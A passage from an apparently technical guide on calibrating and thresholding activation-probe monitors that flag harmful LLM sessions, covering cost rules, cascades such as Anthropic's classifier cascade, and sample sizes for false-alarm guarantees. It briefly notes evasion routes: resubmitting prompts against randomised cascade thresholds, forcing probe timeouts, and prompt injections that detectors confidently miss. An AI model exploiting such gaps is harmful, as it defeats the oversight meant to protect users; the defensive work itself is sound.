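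When the operator takes each feature's maximum over the text, as Tillman and Mossing did, the meaning of a zero also depends on the text's length. If a feature were active at random on one token in 8,000, its maximum would be zero in 94% of texts with 500 tokens but in only 8% of texts with 20,000. Real features are active in clusters, so the difference would be smaller, but an operator should estimate the probability for a zero separately for short and long sessions.

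Calibrating each feature separately and multiplying the resulting odds would count the same evidence more than once. In an extreme example from Kull and colleagues, a classifier treats k copies of one perfectly calibrated feature as independent, so its logits are k times too large. Dividing the logits by k would fix that classifier, but features overlap to different degrees in different sessions, so no single slope could fix a whole set of sessions.

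It is better to combine the features in a regularised logistic regression and calibrate its single output. Each feature can enter the regression twice, as a yes-or-no input for whether it is active and as its value. The operator must choose the features and fit the regression without using the calibration set, because with half a million features and a few dozen harmful examples, some features will separate the classes by chance. The combined score may have its own spike, because every session where all the chosen features are zero gets the same score. If many sessions share that score, the operator should estimate their probability of harm separately.

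### Calibrating probes for medical answers

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested calibration maps on real probes, although the event being predicted was a correct medical answer rather than harm. They took 500 exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand notes and casual internet writing. They trained linear probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style, using four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The other 100 questions gave 200 test cases per style. They fitted the maps on half of these cases and tested them on the other half.

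| Style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical notes | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the small calibration sample. But overfitting should have hurt it on textbook style too, where the two methods were almost equal. It isn't entirely clear from the paper whether the researchers fitted a separate map for each style. If they fitted the maps on textbook cases and applied them to the other styles, the change of style could explain much of the gap.

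After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, the researchers' threshold for good calibration. That threshold is too strict for about 100 test cases in ten bins, where noise alone can produce an ECE of about 0.1. Sample size also affects the raw ECE, which averaged about 0.29 for the same probes on all 200 cases instead of 0.341. The improvement from Platt scaling is too large for noise to explain, but the probes' true ECE after scaling may be lower than the measured 0.135.

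The best threshold changed far more with writing style than the ranking did. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best balanced the errors was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual writing. These thresholds are noisy because the researchers chose them on the test cases. Even so, a single map would probably be wrong for most of the four styles.

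A map can't restore ranking that the probe has lost. The mean AUROC was 0.775 on new textbook questions, and it changed as follows:

| What changed | Mean loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Questions from the MMLU-medical collection | 0.12 |
| Questions from the MedMCQA collection | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60, so a perfect calibration map would give nearly every answer a probability close to the base rate. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions didn't help, which suggests the problem is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. Training on all four styles reduced the loss from style, recovering an average of 0.061 in the three styles other than textbook.

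On one statistics question, the probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct one 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which reduced the overconfidence but still ranked the wrong answer higher.

### Results on other confidence signals

Research on signals other than probes gives mixed evidence about which map is best. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a language model to estimate from the text alone whether another model's answer is correct. On four models not seen in training, the pooled ECE was 0.259. With 100 labelled answers, Platt scaling reduced this to 0.076 and isotonic regression to 0.058. On subject areas missing from the training data, Platt scaling did better, reducing the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, compared with 0.080 for isotonic regression.

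Correct and incorrect answers are both common on most of these tests, so 100 labels include many of each. A misuse monitor may need more labels, because a random sample of 100 sessions from the running example would almost certainly contain no harmful ones.

Shen's study shows that a nearly useless signal can have a low ECE. The small model Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of school science questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.030, but the AUROC was only 0.516, so the calibrated confidence gave little information beyond the model's average accuracy.

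The choice of map often makes little difference. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, though temperature scaling was generally ineffective. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression was consistently better on mathematics questions.

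Calibration can make a good classifier worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five methods on 21 kinds of classifier for tabular data. On average, beta calibration lowered log loss by 13.7%, Platt scaling lowered it by 9.8%, and isotonic regression raised it slightly. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in only half. Some of the strongest classifiers did best with no map, which may be partly because setting data aside for calibration left less for training. An operator should therefore include the probe's own base-rate-corrected probabilities in any comparison of maps.

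### Choosing a map

The scikit-learn documentation recommends more than about 1,000 samples for isotonic regression, citing *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005). When harm is rare, the number of harmful cases is a better guide than the total. The cutoffs below are rough judgements and assume the calibration set also has plenty of benign sessions with high scores.

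| Independent harmful cases | Suggested map |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | None. Use the score for ranking and treat any probability as a guess |
| 10 to 50 | Platt scaling, always with an interval |
| 50 to 200 | Platt scaling, or beta calibration if the points bend on logit axes |
| 200 to 1,000 | Whichever of Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression has the lowest log loss on held-out cases |
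| More than 1,000 | Isotonic regression where each step has many cases, and a Platt or beta curve above that |

Variants of the same attack should count as roughly one case. If the best two maps have similar log loss, the operator should choose the one with fewer parameters. If the two maps give different probabilities for the highest scores, extra labels in that range would help more than a more complex map.

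An interval around the probability is useful when the operator would act differently at its two ends. The operator can compute one by bootstrapping: randomly drawing groups of related sessions with replacement, refitting the map, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the fitted probabilities at each score form the interval. These intervals are computed in advance, so the live monitor only has to look them up. They account for uncertainty from the limited sample, but not for the chance that the map has the wrong shape or that new traffic differs from the calibration set.

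Venn–Abers prediction gives an interval without assuming a particular shape for the map from scores to probabilities. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) develops the method for large datasets. It fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new session labelled benign and once with it labelled harmful, and reports both probabilities. In the nine-case example above, a new case with the highest score would get a range from 67% to 100% instead of an overconfident 100%. The pair has a calibration guarantee if the new session comes from the same mix as the calibration set, but merging the two values into one number loses that guarantee. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, Venn–Abers prediction lowered log loss the most, by 14.2%, but more than doubled the computing time for each prediction. A monitor with a single score per session can avoid most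 of the extra time by calculating the pairs in advance.

An ensemble can help by combining several maps or several probes. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2018) combines maps, which makes the result less dependent on where any one map bends. This is an easy improvement when the operator has hundreds of harmful cases, but it can't make up for having only a few. To combine probes, the operator divides the labelled data into, say, five parts, trains a probe on four of them, fits its map on the fifth and repeats this for each part. The monitor then averages the five calibrated probabilities. Every harmful case helps to train four probes and calibrate the fifth, which is valuable when there are only 50. Five linear probes still take very little computation, but the operator has to maintain five maps, so a single probe is simpler once there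 are enough harmful cases for separate training and calibration sets.

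## Setting thresholds and choosing actions

To choose an action, an operator has to consider the calibrated probability of harm and compare the damage from acting on a benign session with the damage from letting a harmful one continue. For example, an operator might block a session with a 1% chance of harm if the harm would be catastrophic, but ignore it if the harm would be trivial.

### The cost rule

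The classic rule, which Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed harmful session. If a session has probability p of being harmful, acting on it costs (1 − p)·C_false on average, and leaving it alone costs p·C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_false, that is, when p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss).

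If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best alarm threshold is a harm probability of 1/101, or about 1%. The log-odds of harm in the running example are 4s − 17.21, so the probability reaches 1/101 at a score of 3.15. That threshold catches about 80 of the 100 harmful sessions and raises about 810 false alarms a day. Only 9% of the alarms are real, but at this ratio the benefit of catching those sessions outweighs the harm of the false alarms.

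If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the day's errors add up to about 2,800 units, mostly from the 20 missed sessions. With a threshold of 2.33, the loss would be about 10,400 units, more than the 10,000 with no monitor.

Operators can rarely say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but a rough estimate is often good enough. If a miss were actually 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would be 2.98. Keeping the threshold at 3.15 would increase the total harm from misses and false alarms by only about 6%.

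Correct decisions can also incur losses. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) states the rule with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. Suppose a review incurs a loss of 1 whether or not the session is harmful, a miss incurs a loss of 100, and reviewers miss a tenth of the harmful sessions they review. If p is the probability that a session is harmful, the expected loss is 1 + 10p with a review and 100p without one, so a review is worthwhile when p is above 1/90.

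### False-alarm budgets and review capacity

Many operators set thresholds without weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed detections. One way is to set a false-alarm budget, which Gao formalises as choosing the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that keep the false positive rate within the budget. Another is to fix the review capacity and have reviewers take the highest-scoring sessions each day until their time runs out.

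The next table compares the three rules in the running example, first with the usual 100 harmful sessions a day and then with 1,000. It assumes that the operator notices the change in the base rate and updates the probabilities.

| Rule | 100 harmful sessions a day | 1,000 harmful sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 100 false alarms | Threshold 3.15, 80% caught, 810 false alarms | Threshold 2.58, 92% caught, 5,000 false alarms |
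| At most 0.1% of benign sessions flagged | Threshold 3.09, 82% caught, 1,000 false alarms | Threshold 3.09, 82% caught, 1,000 false alarms |
| 500 reviews a day | Threshold 3.34, 75% caught, 425 false alarms | Threshold 4.06, 48% caught, 24 false alarms |

Only the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. To meet a false-alarm budget, the operator needs a ranking and a quantile of the benign scores, here the score that 0.1% of benign sessions exceed. Guaranteeing the budget from a limited sample takes extra care. A threshold based on review capacity needs no labels, because the operator can take the quantile from live traffic.

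Setting the threshold by fixed review capacity is simple, but reviewers see a smaller share of harmful sessions when harm becomes more common. The threshold rises, and the share they see drops from three-quarters to less than half. Under the cost rule the threshold would fall, and under a budget it would stay the same.

With a calibration map, an operator can calculate how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify a given threshold. The 0.1% budget puts the threshold at a probability of about 0.8%, which is right if a miss is about 128 times as bad as a false alarm. The limit of 500 reviews corresponds to a ratio of about 48. If the operator believes the true ratio is in the thousands, the service needs more reviewers or a better probe.

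A single false-alarm budget for the whole service can also let most of the false alarms fall on one group of users. A thousand false alarms are 0.1% of the example's benign traffic, but if they all came from a security tool with 100,000 sessions, they would affect 1% of that tool's sessions. Gao suggests limiting the false-alarm rate of the worst-affected group or giving each group its own budget, though each group then needs enough labelled cases to set a threshold.

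### When one threshold is enough

An operator can reasonably skip calibration if the monitor has one threshold and one action. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the operator loses nothing by using miscalibrated scores, provided that the true probability never falls as the score rises and the threshold is set correctly. In the running example, acting on raw scores above 3.15 gives the same decisions as acting on calibrated probabilities above 1/101.

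Applying the 1% threshold to probabilities that still assume balanced classes would be a mistake. Those probabilities reach 1% at a score of 0.85, so the monitor would raise about 198,000 false alarms a day.

The operator still needs labelled data to find the raw score at which the probability crosses the cut, but the data can come from sessions that score near it. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that, for one fixed ratio of costs, a classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of the cut. In the running example, about 875 sessions a day score between 3.0 and 3.3, and about eight of them are harmful. Labelling the sessions in this range for a few days would test the 1% cut much better than a reliability diagram of all the traffic.

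It is also a mistake to trust a calibration map that is accurate on average but wrong near the threshold. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested models that return a probability for each option in a list, and found that a single temperature failed to calibrate the tail of the probability scale. The threshold falls in that tail when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

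The case for a full map is stronger when the base rate is uncertain or the score has several uses. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the cost rule puts the threshold between 3.73 and 2.58, and the map has to be accurate across that whole range. Flores and colleagues make the same argument for medical tests used in populations with different rates of disease. Several decisions may also depend on one score. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives the example of a predicted risk of heart disease, which a doctor might use both to prescribe a drug and to recommend a procedure. The survey *Classifier Calibration* notes that recalibrating once serves all such decision rules, whereas a tuned threshold serves only one. An operator who wants to combine a probe with another signal also needs both on a common scale.

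Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee the best decisions. In the earlier example, 1,000 sessions had a calibrated probability of 0.2, but the true probability was 0.1 for the 500 in English and 0.3 for the 500 in other languages. With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor would act on none of them, although acting on those in other languages would reduce expected loss. With a threshold of 0.05, it would act on all of them, which is right for both groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this kind of hidden variation increases expected loss only when the individual probabilities lie on both sides of the threshold. No calibration map or threshold based on the score alone can remove that added loss.

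### Matching probabilities to actions

The same reasoning applies to a monitor with several possible actions. The operator estimates the loss from each action in a benign session and in a harmful one, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss at each probability of harm. A stronger action is better than a weaker one when the odds of harm exceed the loss it adds in a benign session divided by the loss it prevents in a harmful one.

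Here is an invented set of costs for the running example. The harmful column includes whatever harm the action fails to prevent.

| Action | Cost if benign | Cost if harmful | Best when probability is | Sessions a day | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0 | 1,000 | Below 0.02% | 985,000 | 3 |
| Send to a stronger classifier | 0.1 | 500 | 0.02% to 1% | 14,100 | 16 |
| Ask a human | 3 | 200 | 1% to 11% | 780 | 21 |
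| Pause and check | 15 | 100 | 11% to 50% | 93 | 21 |
| Block | 115 | 0 | Above 50% | 47 | 38 |

For instance, compared with using the stronger classifier, asking a human increases the loss by 2.9 for a benign session and reduces it by 300 for a harmful one. Asking a human is therefore the better choice once the odds of harm exceed 2.9/300, or a probability of about 1%.

The operator may have to adjust these bands to fit the reviewers' capacity. If reviewers could handle only 500 sessions a day, the operator would have to raise the lower edge of the review band to about 1.5%. Only 3% of the sessions in the band are harmful, so reviewers might also stop trusting the alarms, as Axelsson warned.

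Using multiple bands also requires a more accurate calibration map, since an error at any edge sends sessions to the wrong action. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in an AI system's input) used to allow, block or escalate inputs. On 47,611 held-out examples, a version of the Prompt Guard 2 classifier had an ECE of 0.571 even after temperature scaling. Its probabilities were off by more than 0.5 on average, so bands like those in the table would not have reflected the actual risk.

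### Late and missing scores

The monitor also has to produce its score in time for the action to be useful. Pausing or blocking an answer as the model writes it requires an inline probe. An asynchronous probe is enough for logging and later review, and it doesn't delay the answer.

The delay from an inline probe grows with the number of tokens and layers it reads. *Undercurrent* reports that eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token to GPT-2 on a laptop processor, or 2.7% of the model's time per token. The share could be larger on a graphics processor, where the model runs much faster. In the serving engine vLLM, waiting for one session's probe also delays every other session in the same batch.

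If an inline probe misses its time limit, the system can "fail open" and let the model continue, or "fail closed" and stop the request. The cost rule also applies here, because a session without a score still has some probability of being harmful. Suppose 1,000 of the example's sessions time out each day for reasons unrelated to their content. About 0.1 of them, or 0.01%, would be harmful, so with a 1% threshold the system should fail open. But if attackers learned to cause timeouts and 20 more harmful sessions timed out each day, about 2% of the timeouts would be harmful, and the system should fail closed.

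*Undercurrent* leaves this choice to the operator. By default, after five consecutive timeouts or errors, it drops the time limit, logs a warning and sends a flag to the system that records the probe's results. An operator who relies on the limit to keep the service fast needs to watch for that flag.

An overloaded asynchronous probe can lose data. In one test, a deliberately slow probe processed only about half of the activations when the software could discard the excess. Making the model wait for the probe prevented this loss but cut generation speed by 53%. Missing tokens can lower a session's maximum score but not raise it, so a calibration map fitted on complete sessions would understate the risk. The monitor should record how much of each session it scored and treat a missing score as unknown, not as zero.

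### Cascades with two thresholds

A probe needs two thresholds to decide the obvious cases in a cascade and pass on the rest. It clears sessions that score below the lower threshold and raises an alarm by itself for those that score above the upper one.

A band placed symmetrically around 50% is simple but can work badly when harm is rare. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses such a band with a probe that starts out linear and adds terms for interactions between activations, stopping as soon as its probability leaves the band. On a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, stopping early matched the full probe's performance while using only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe.

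Suppose the running example used a band from 10% to 90%. With probabilities calibrated for balanced classes, about 5,400 benign sessions a day would land above the band and raise alarms without a second check. Correcting for the base rate would fix that, but about 40 of the 100 harmful sessions would then fall below the band, and the probe would clear them.

Kramár and colleagues instead chose their thresholds based on errors. To set a single threshold for their Gemini probe, they minimised the weighted error described earlier, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. None of the validation sets they list contains such questions, so the weight of 2 seems to have affected the reported test error but not the threshold.

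These weights make the FPR count ten times as much as the miss rate, but one false alarm changes the FPR far less than one miss changes the miss rate, because benign sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones. In the running example, one more miss raises the miss rate by one percentage point, while one more false alarm raises the FPR by 0.0001 points. Even with the tenfold weight on the FPR, each miss counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. If 1% of sessions were harmful, the same weights would make a miss count only about ten times as much. An operator who copies the weights to a service with a different base rate will therefore get a different trade-off between misses and false alarms.

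The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they selected, the higher weight cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised the FPR on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

For the cascade, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to a language model, then let the probe decide more of them step by step. At each step, the probe takes over either the lowest-scoring prompts, which it clears, or the highest-scoring ones, which it flags, depending on which adds less error per language model call saved. Every stopping point gives a pair of thresholds, and together these pairs trace the best available trade-off between cost and error. Choosing the pair with the lowest error requires no randomness, but meeting a cost target that falls between two pairs could require choosing between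 them at random. Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this randomness by resubmitting a prompt until it gets through.

The test error, a weighted average of the same kind, was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The best cascade had a lower error than either and sent under 10% of prompts to Flash (the paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another). A cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. Sending more prompts to Flash than the best cascade did increased the error, presumably because the probe was more accurate than Flash on prompts with very high or very low probe scores.

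However, the error bars are wide, and most overlap. The researchers also chose the best operating points using the test data, which they consider harmless because they varied only one parameter. The evidence that a cascade saves money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

A cascade that sends only uncertain cases to a second stage can't catch harmful sessions that the probe clears with high confidence. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three prompt-injection detectors on five kinds of attack data that differed from the data used to set their threshold. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but in every case the detectors scored the missed attacks as almost certainly benign. Passing on only the uncertain cases would have caught hardly any of them. An operator can estimate how often this happens by sending the second stage a random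 sample of the sessions that the probe clears.

### Anthropic's production cascade

The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has no upper threshold for the probe, because high-scoring exchanges always go to a second stage. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score crosses its threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

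final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

During a month of shadow deployment starting in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The full system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability.

Most of the savings came from making the first stage use almost no computation. An earlier version screened all the traffic with a small language model, which used about a third as much computation per exchange as the second stage and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of computation, that version took about 0.33 for screening and 0.10 for the second stage. With a probe, screening takes almost none and the second stage takes about 0.055, so the total is roughly an eighth of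 what it was. The new system needs about 40 times less computation than the single classifier that Anthropic had tried before building cascades.

In that earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, if used alone. They set the first stage's threshold loosely enough to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage. This keeps the cascade within its false-alarm budget, because it can flag only exchanges that the second stage would have flagged alone. This limit doesn't apply to the production system, where a high probe logit can push an exchange over the threshold even if the classifier alone would have let it through.

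### Calibrating the second stage

A threshold set on all traffic can keep flags within a budget, but it doesn't give the probability that an escalated session is harmful. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes document-filtering cascades in which each stage processes only the items that reach it. In a safety monitor, the sessions that reach a later stage differ from ordinary traffic in two ways.

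First, harm is more common among the sessions that reach the second stage. If the probe in the running example forwards every session scoring above 2.33, the second stage's base rate is about 0.95% instead of 0.01%.

Second, the benign sessions that the probe passes on are the ones that look suspicious. In the section on base rates, just under half of a second classifier's alarms were real, assuming its mistakes were independent of the probe's. If it instead had the same score distributions and threshold as the probe, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.5 within each class, it would flag about 13% of the benign sessions passed on instead of 1%, and only about 7% of its alarms would be real. An operator who measured the classifier's error rates on ordinary traffic would not detect this increase in false alarms.

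The operator should therefore fit the second stage's calibration map on labelled sessions that the first stage forwarded, and refit it whenever the first threshold changes.

Correlation between monitors also matters when the operator combines their probabilities. Suppose the base rate of harm is 0.01% and two monitors each give a session a 1% probability of harm. The evidence from each monitor then multiplies the odds of harm by about 100. If the evidence is independent, the operator can multiply the odds by 100 twice, which gives a probability of about 50%. If the second monitor merely duplicates the first, the probability stays at 1%. If the scores are distributed as in the running example and have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is about 4.5%.

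A probe and a text classifier probably provide less redundant evidence than two text classifiers do. On attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between their probe and a small language-model classifier than between two language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and equal weights worked nearly as well as any others. The probe and the small classifier were still correlated, so multiplying their odds would have overstated the evidence.

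Averaging the logits makes the opposite error. If two monitors each give a probability of 1%, the averaged logit also corresponds to 1%, which is right only if the monitors duplicate each other. This doesn't matter for a threshold tuned on the averaged score, but the average needs its own calibration map before it can be read as a probability. With enough labels, a better option is to fit a logistic regression on both logits, using the sessions that reach the second stage. Labels are easier to collect there because, in the running example, a random sample of 1,000 escalated sessions would contain about ten harmful ones, compared with 0.1 in a sample of all traffic.

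## How much data a false-alarm guarantee needs

The thresholds in the running example depend on knowing the exact distribution of benign scores. A real operator has only a sample of benign sessions, and a threshold that flags 1% of the sample may flag more or less than 1% of future benign traffic. An operator who promises to keep false alarms within a budget has to allow for that difference, and the allowance has to be larger when the sample is smaller.

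### Why the 99th percentile is not enough

Suppose an operator scores 1,000 randomly chosen benign sessions and sets the threshold so that ten of them, or 1%, score above it. If many operators did this with separate samples, 95% of them would get a true FPR between about 0.55% and 1.8%, or 5,500 to 18,000 false alarms a day in the running example. About 58% of the operators would exceed the 1% budget.

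Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show the same problem with a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases, with scores distributed Normal(0,1) in one class and Normal(2,1) in the other. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the lower-scoring class. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because it reuses the same sample.

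The error can be large in real detectors too. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) set a threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 randomly chosen cases and tested it on another 800. Over 20 random splits, the measured FPR ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, which is about the spread that sampling noise alone would produce.

### A guarantee from ranked scores

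An operator can get a guarantee by making the threshold strict enough. The operator ranks the scores of m independent benign units from highest to lowest and uses the r-th highest as the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above it.

Now replace each score with the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. For a random benign unit, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The r-th highest score has the r-th smallest share, and that share is the threshold's true FPR. The r-th smallest of m uniform random numbers follows a known distribution, so

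true FPR ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1), with mean r/(m + 1).

The true FPR exceeds a budget α only if fewer than r of the m units came from the top α of benign traffic. The chance of this is a binomial sum:

Pr(FPR > α) = Σ C(m, j)·α^j·(1 − α)^(m − j), for j from 0 to r − 1.

The operator chooses an acceptable risk of failure δ, often 5%, and uses the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. With 100 benign units and a 10% budget, a threshold at the fifth-highest score has a 2.4% chance of exceeding the budget, and one at the sixth-highest has a 5.8% chance, so an operator with δ = 5% uses the fifth. If scores can tie, the Beta distribution becomes an upper bound. Gao points out that the guarantee still holds as long as a score equal to the threshold doesn't raise an alarm.

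The strictest available threshold is the highest benign score. With r = 1 the sum reduces to (1 − α)^m, so the guarantee needs at least

m = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

benign units. With fewer, the operator can't certify any threshold this way. The next table gives the minimum at 95% confidence. Its last two columns apply to the running example and show the share of harmful sessions caught, first with the median threshold that the minimum sample would give, then with a threshold that uses up the budget exactly.

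| False-alarm budget | Minimum benign units | Caught with the minimum sample | Caught if the exact threshold were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 69% | 82% |
| 0.081% | 3,697 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47% | 61% |

The 0.081% row is the FPR of the cost rule's threshold of 3.15.

The guarantee doesn't cover how much harm the monitor catches. A probe that gave every session a random score could meet a 0.1% false-alarm budget with the same 2,995 units, but it would catch only about 0.1% of harmful sessions. The detection rates in the table come from the example's bell curves, which an operator wouldn't know.

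A larger sample allows a lower threshold. For a 1% false-alarm budget, an operator with 1,000 benign sessions can use the fifth-highest score as the threshold and would typically catch 92% of harmful sessions in the running example. With 10,000, they can use the 84th-highest and would typically catch almost 95%, so collecting more would gain little.

Raising the confidence takes much less additional data than lowering the budget. For a 0.1% budget, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the minimum from 2,995 to 4,603 examples. The operator needs higher confidence for each probe when choosing among several on the same calibration set, because each probe has its own chance of exceeding the budget. Dividing δ by the number of probes accounts for this, and for 20 probes at 95% overall confidence the minimum is 5,989 examples.

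Researchers who publish probes often have enough benign data for a false-alarm guarantee but set the threshold at the plain percentile. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues' Iris Cyber Probe flagged 38 of 3,846 benign validation traces. Even if those traces were all independent, the 95% upper limit on the true false-positive rate would be about 1.3%. To certify a 1% rate at the same confidence level, the threshold could have flagged at most 28 of them.

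### Finding enough benign units

The units in the formula must be the same kind used in the false-alarm budget. They must also be independent, so 3,000 sessions from 50 users provide far less information than 3,000 independent sessions.

Labelling is less of an obstacle. Almost all traffic is benign, so the operator could treat a random sample as benign without checking it. In the running example, a random sample of 3,697 sessions would have a 31% chance of containing at least one harmful session. Such a session would probably have the highest score in the sample and raise the threshold to around 4. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the monitor would catch only half of the harmful sessions. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) derives a correction that lowers the threshold when some calibration labels are wrong.

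A simpler remedy is to review the few highest-scoring sessions and remove the harmful ones, but mistakes in this review can break the guarantee. If the reviewer removes the highest-scoring benign session, the threshold drops to the second-highest score, and the chance of exceeding the budget rises from 5% to 20%.

An operator with too few benign units could assume a shape for the distribution of their scores. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, wanted to limit one kind of error in a lung cancer dataset to 5%, but had only 31 patients of the relevant type instead of the required 59. Their alternative assumes normally distributed data and has no minimum sample size. An operator using it for a monitor would have to extrapolate to scores higher than any in the sample. Suppose the operator correctly estimated the bell curve for ordinary benign sessions in the running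 example and set the threshold at 3.72 for a 0.01% budget. If the traffic also included the 300 benign sessions a day from security testers in the earlier example, which score like harmful sessions, the true FPR would rise to about 0.028%, nearly three times the budget.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, and extends conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the ranks of calibration scores to limit error rates. For false alarms, the algorithm is:

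1. Score n benign units with the finished monitor.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the benign units that raise an alarm, k.
3. Add one imaginary false alarm, which gives a rate of (k + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Use the lowest threshold for which this rate is at most α.

The method also works for losses other than a simple yes or no, such as the minutes of a user's time that an alarm wastes. If R(t) is the average loss on the calibration set at threshold t and B is the largest possible loss, the condition becomes

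n/(n + 1) × R(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof starts with an operator who can also see the next benign unit. They could choose the lowest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 units within α. Each unit is equally likely to be the new one, so the new unit's expected loss would also be within α. A real operator can't see the new unit and assumes it has the largest possible loss, which can only make the threshold stricter.

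This argument requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. False alarms meet this condition, but the total cost of false alarms and misses does not, because misses increase with the threshold. The algorithm therefore can't certify the expected cost from the previous section. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the true loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

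The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for the operator's particular set. With 1,000 benign sessions and a 1% budget, the algorithm allows nine false alarms in the calibration set. The true FPR then averages just under 1%, but it exceeds 1% for 46% of calibration sets. The researchers also tested the method on finding polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. The share missed averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

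*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests using about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keeps the error rate between 8% and 12% when the target is 10%. That is too few for small false-alarm budgets. With 1,000 benign sessions and a 0.1% budget, the threshold is the highest score among those sessions, and there is a 5% chance that the true FPR is 0.3% or more.

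### Control with high probability

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give a stricter method, which meets the budget for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets:

1. Choose δ, for example 5%.
2. For each candidate threshold, use the calibration set to calculate an upper confidence limit on the true FPR, at confidence 1 − δ.
3. Start from the strictest threshold and lower it for as long as the limit stays within the budget.

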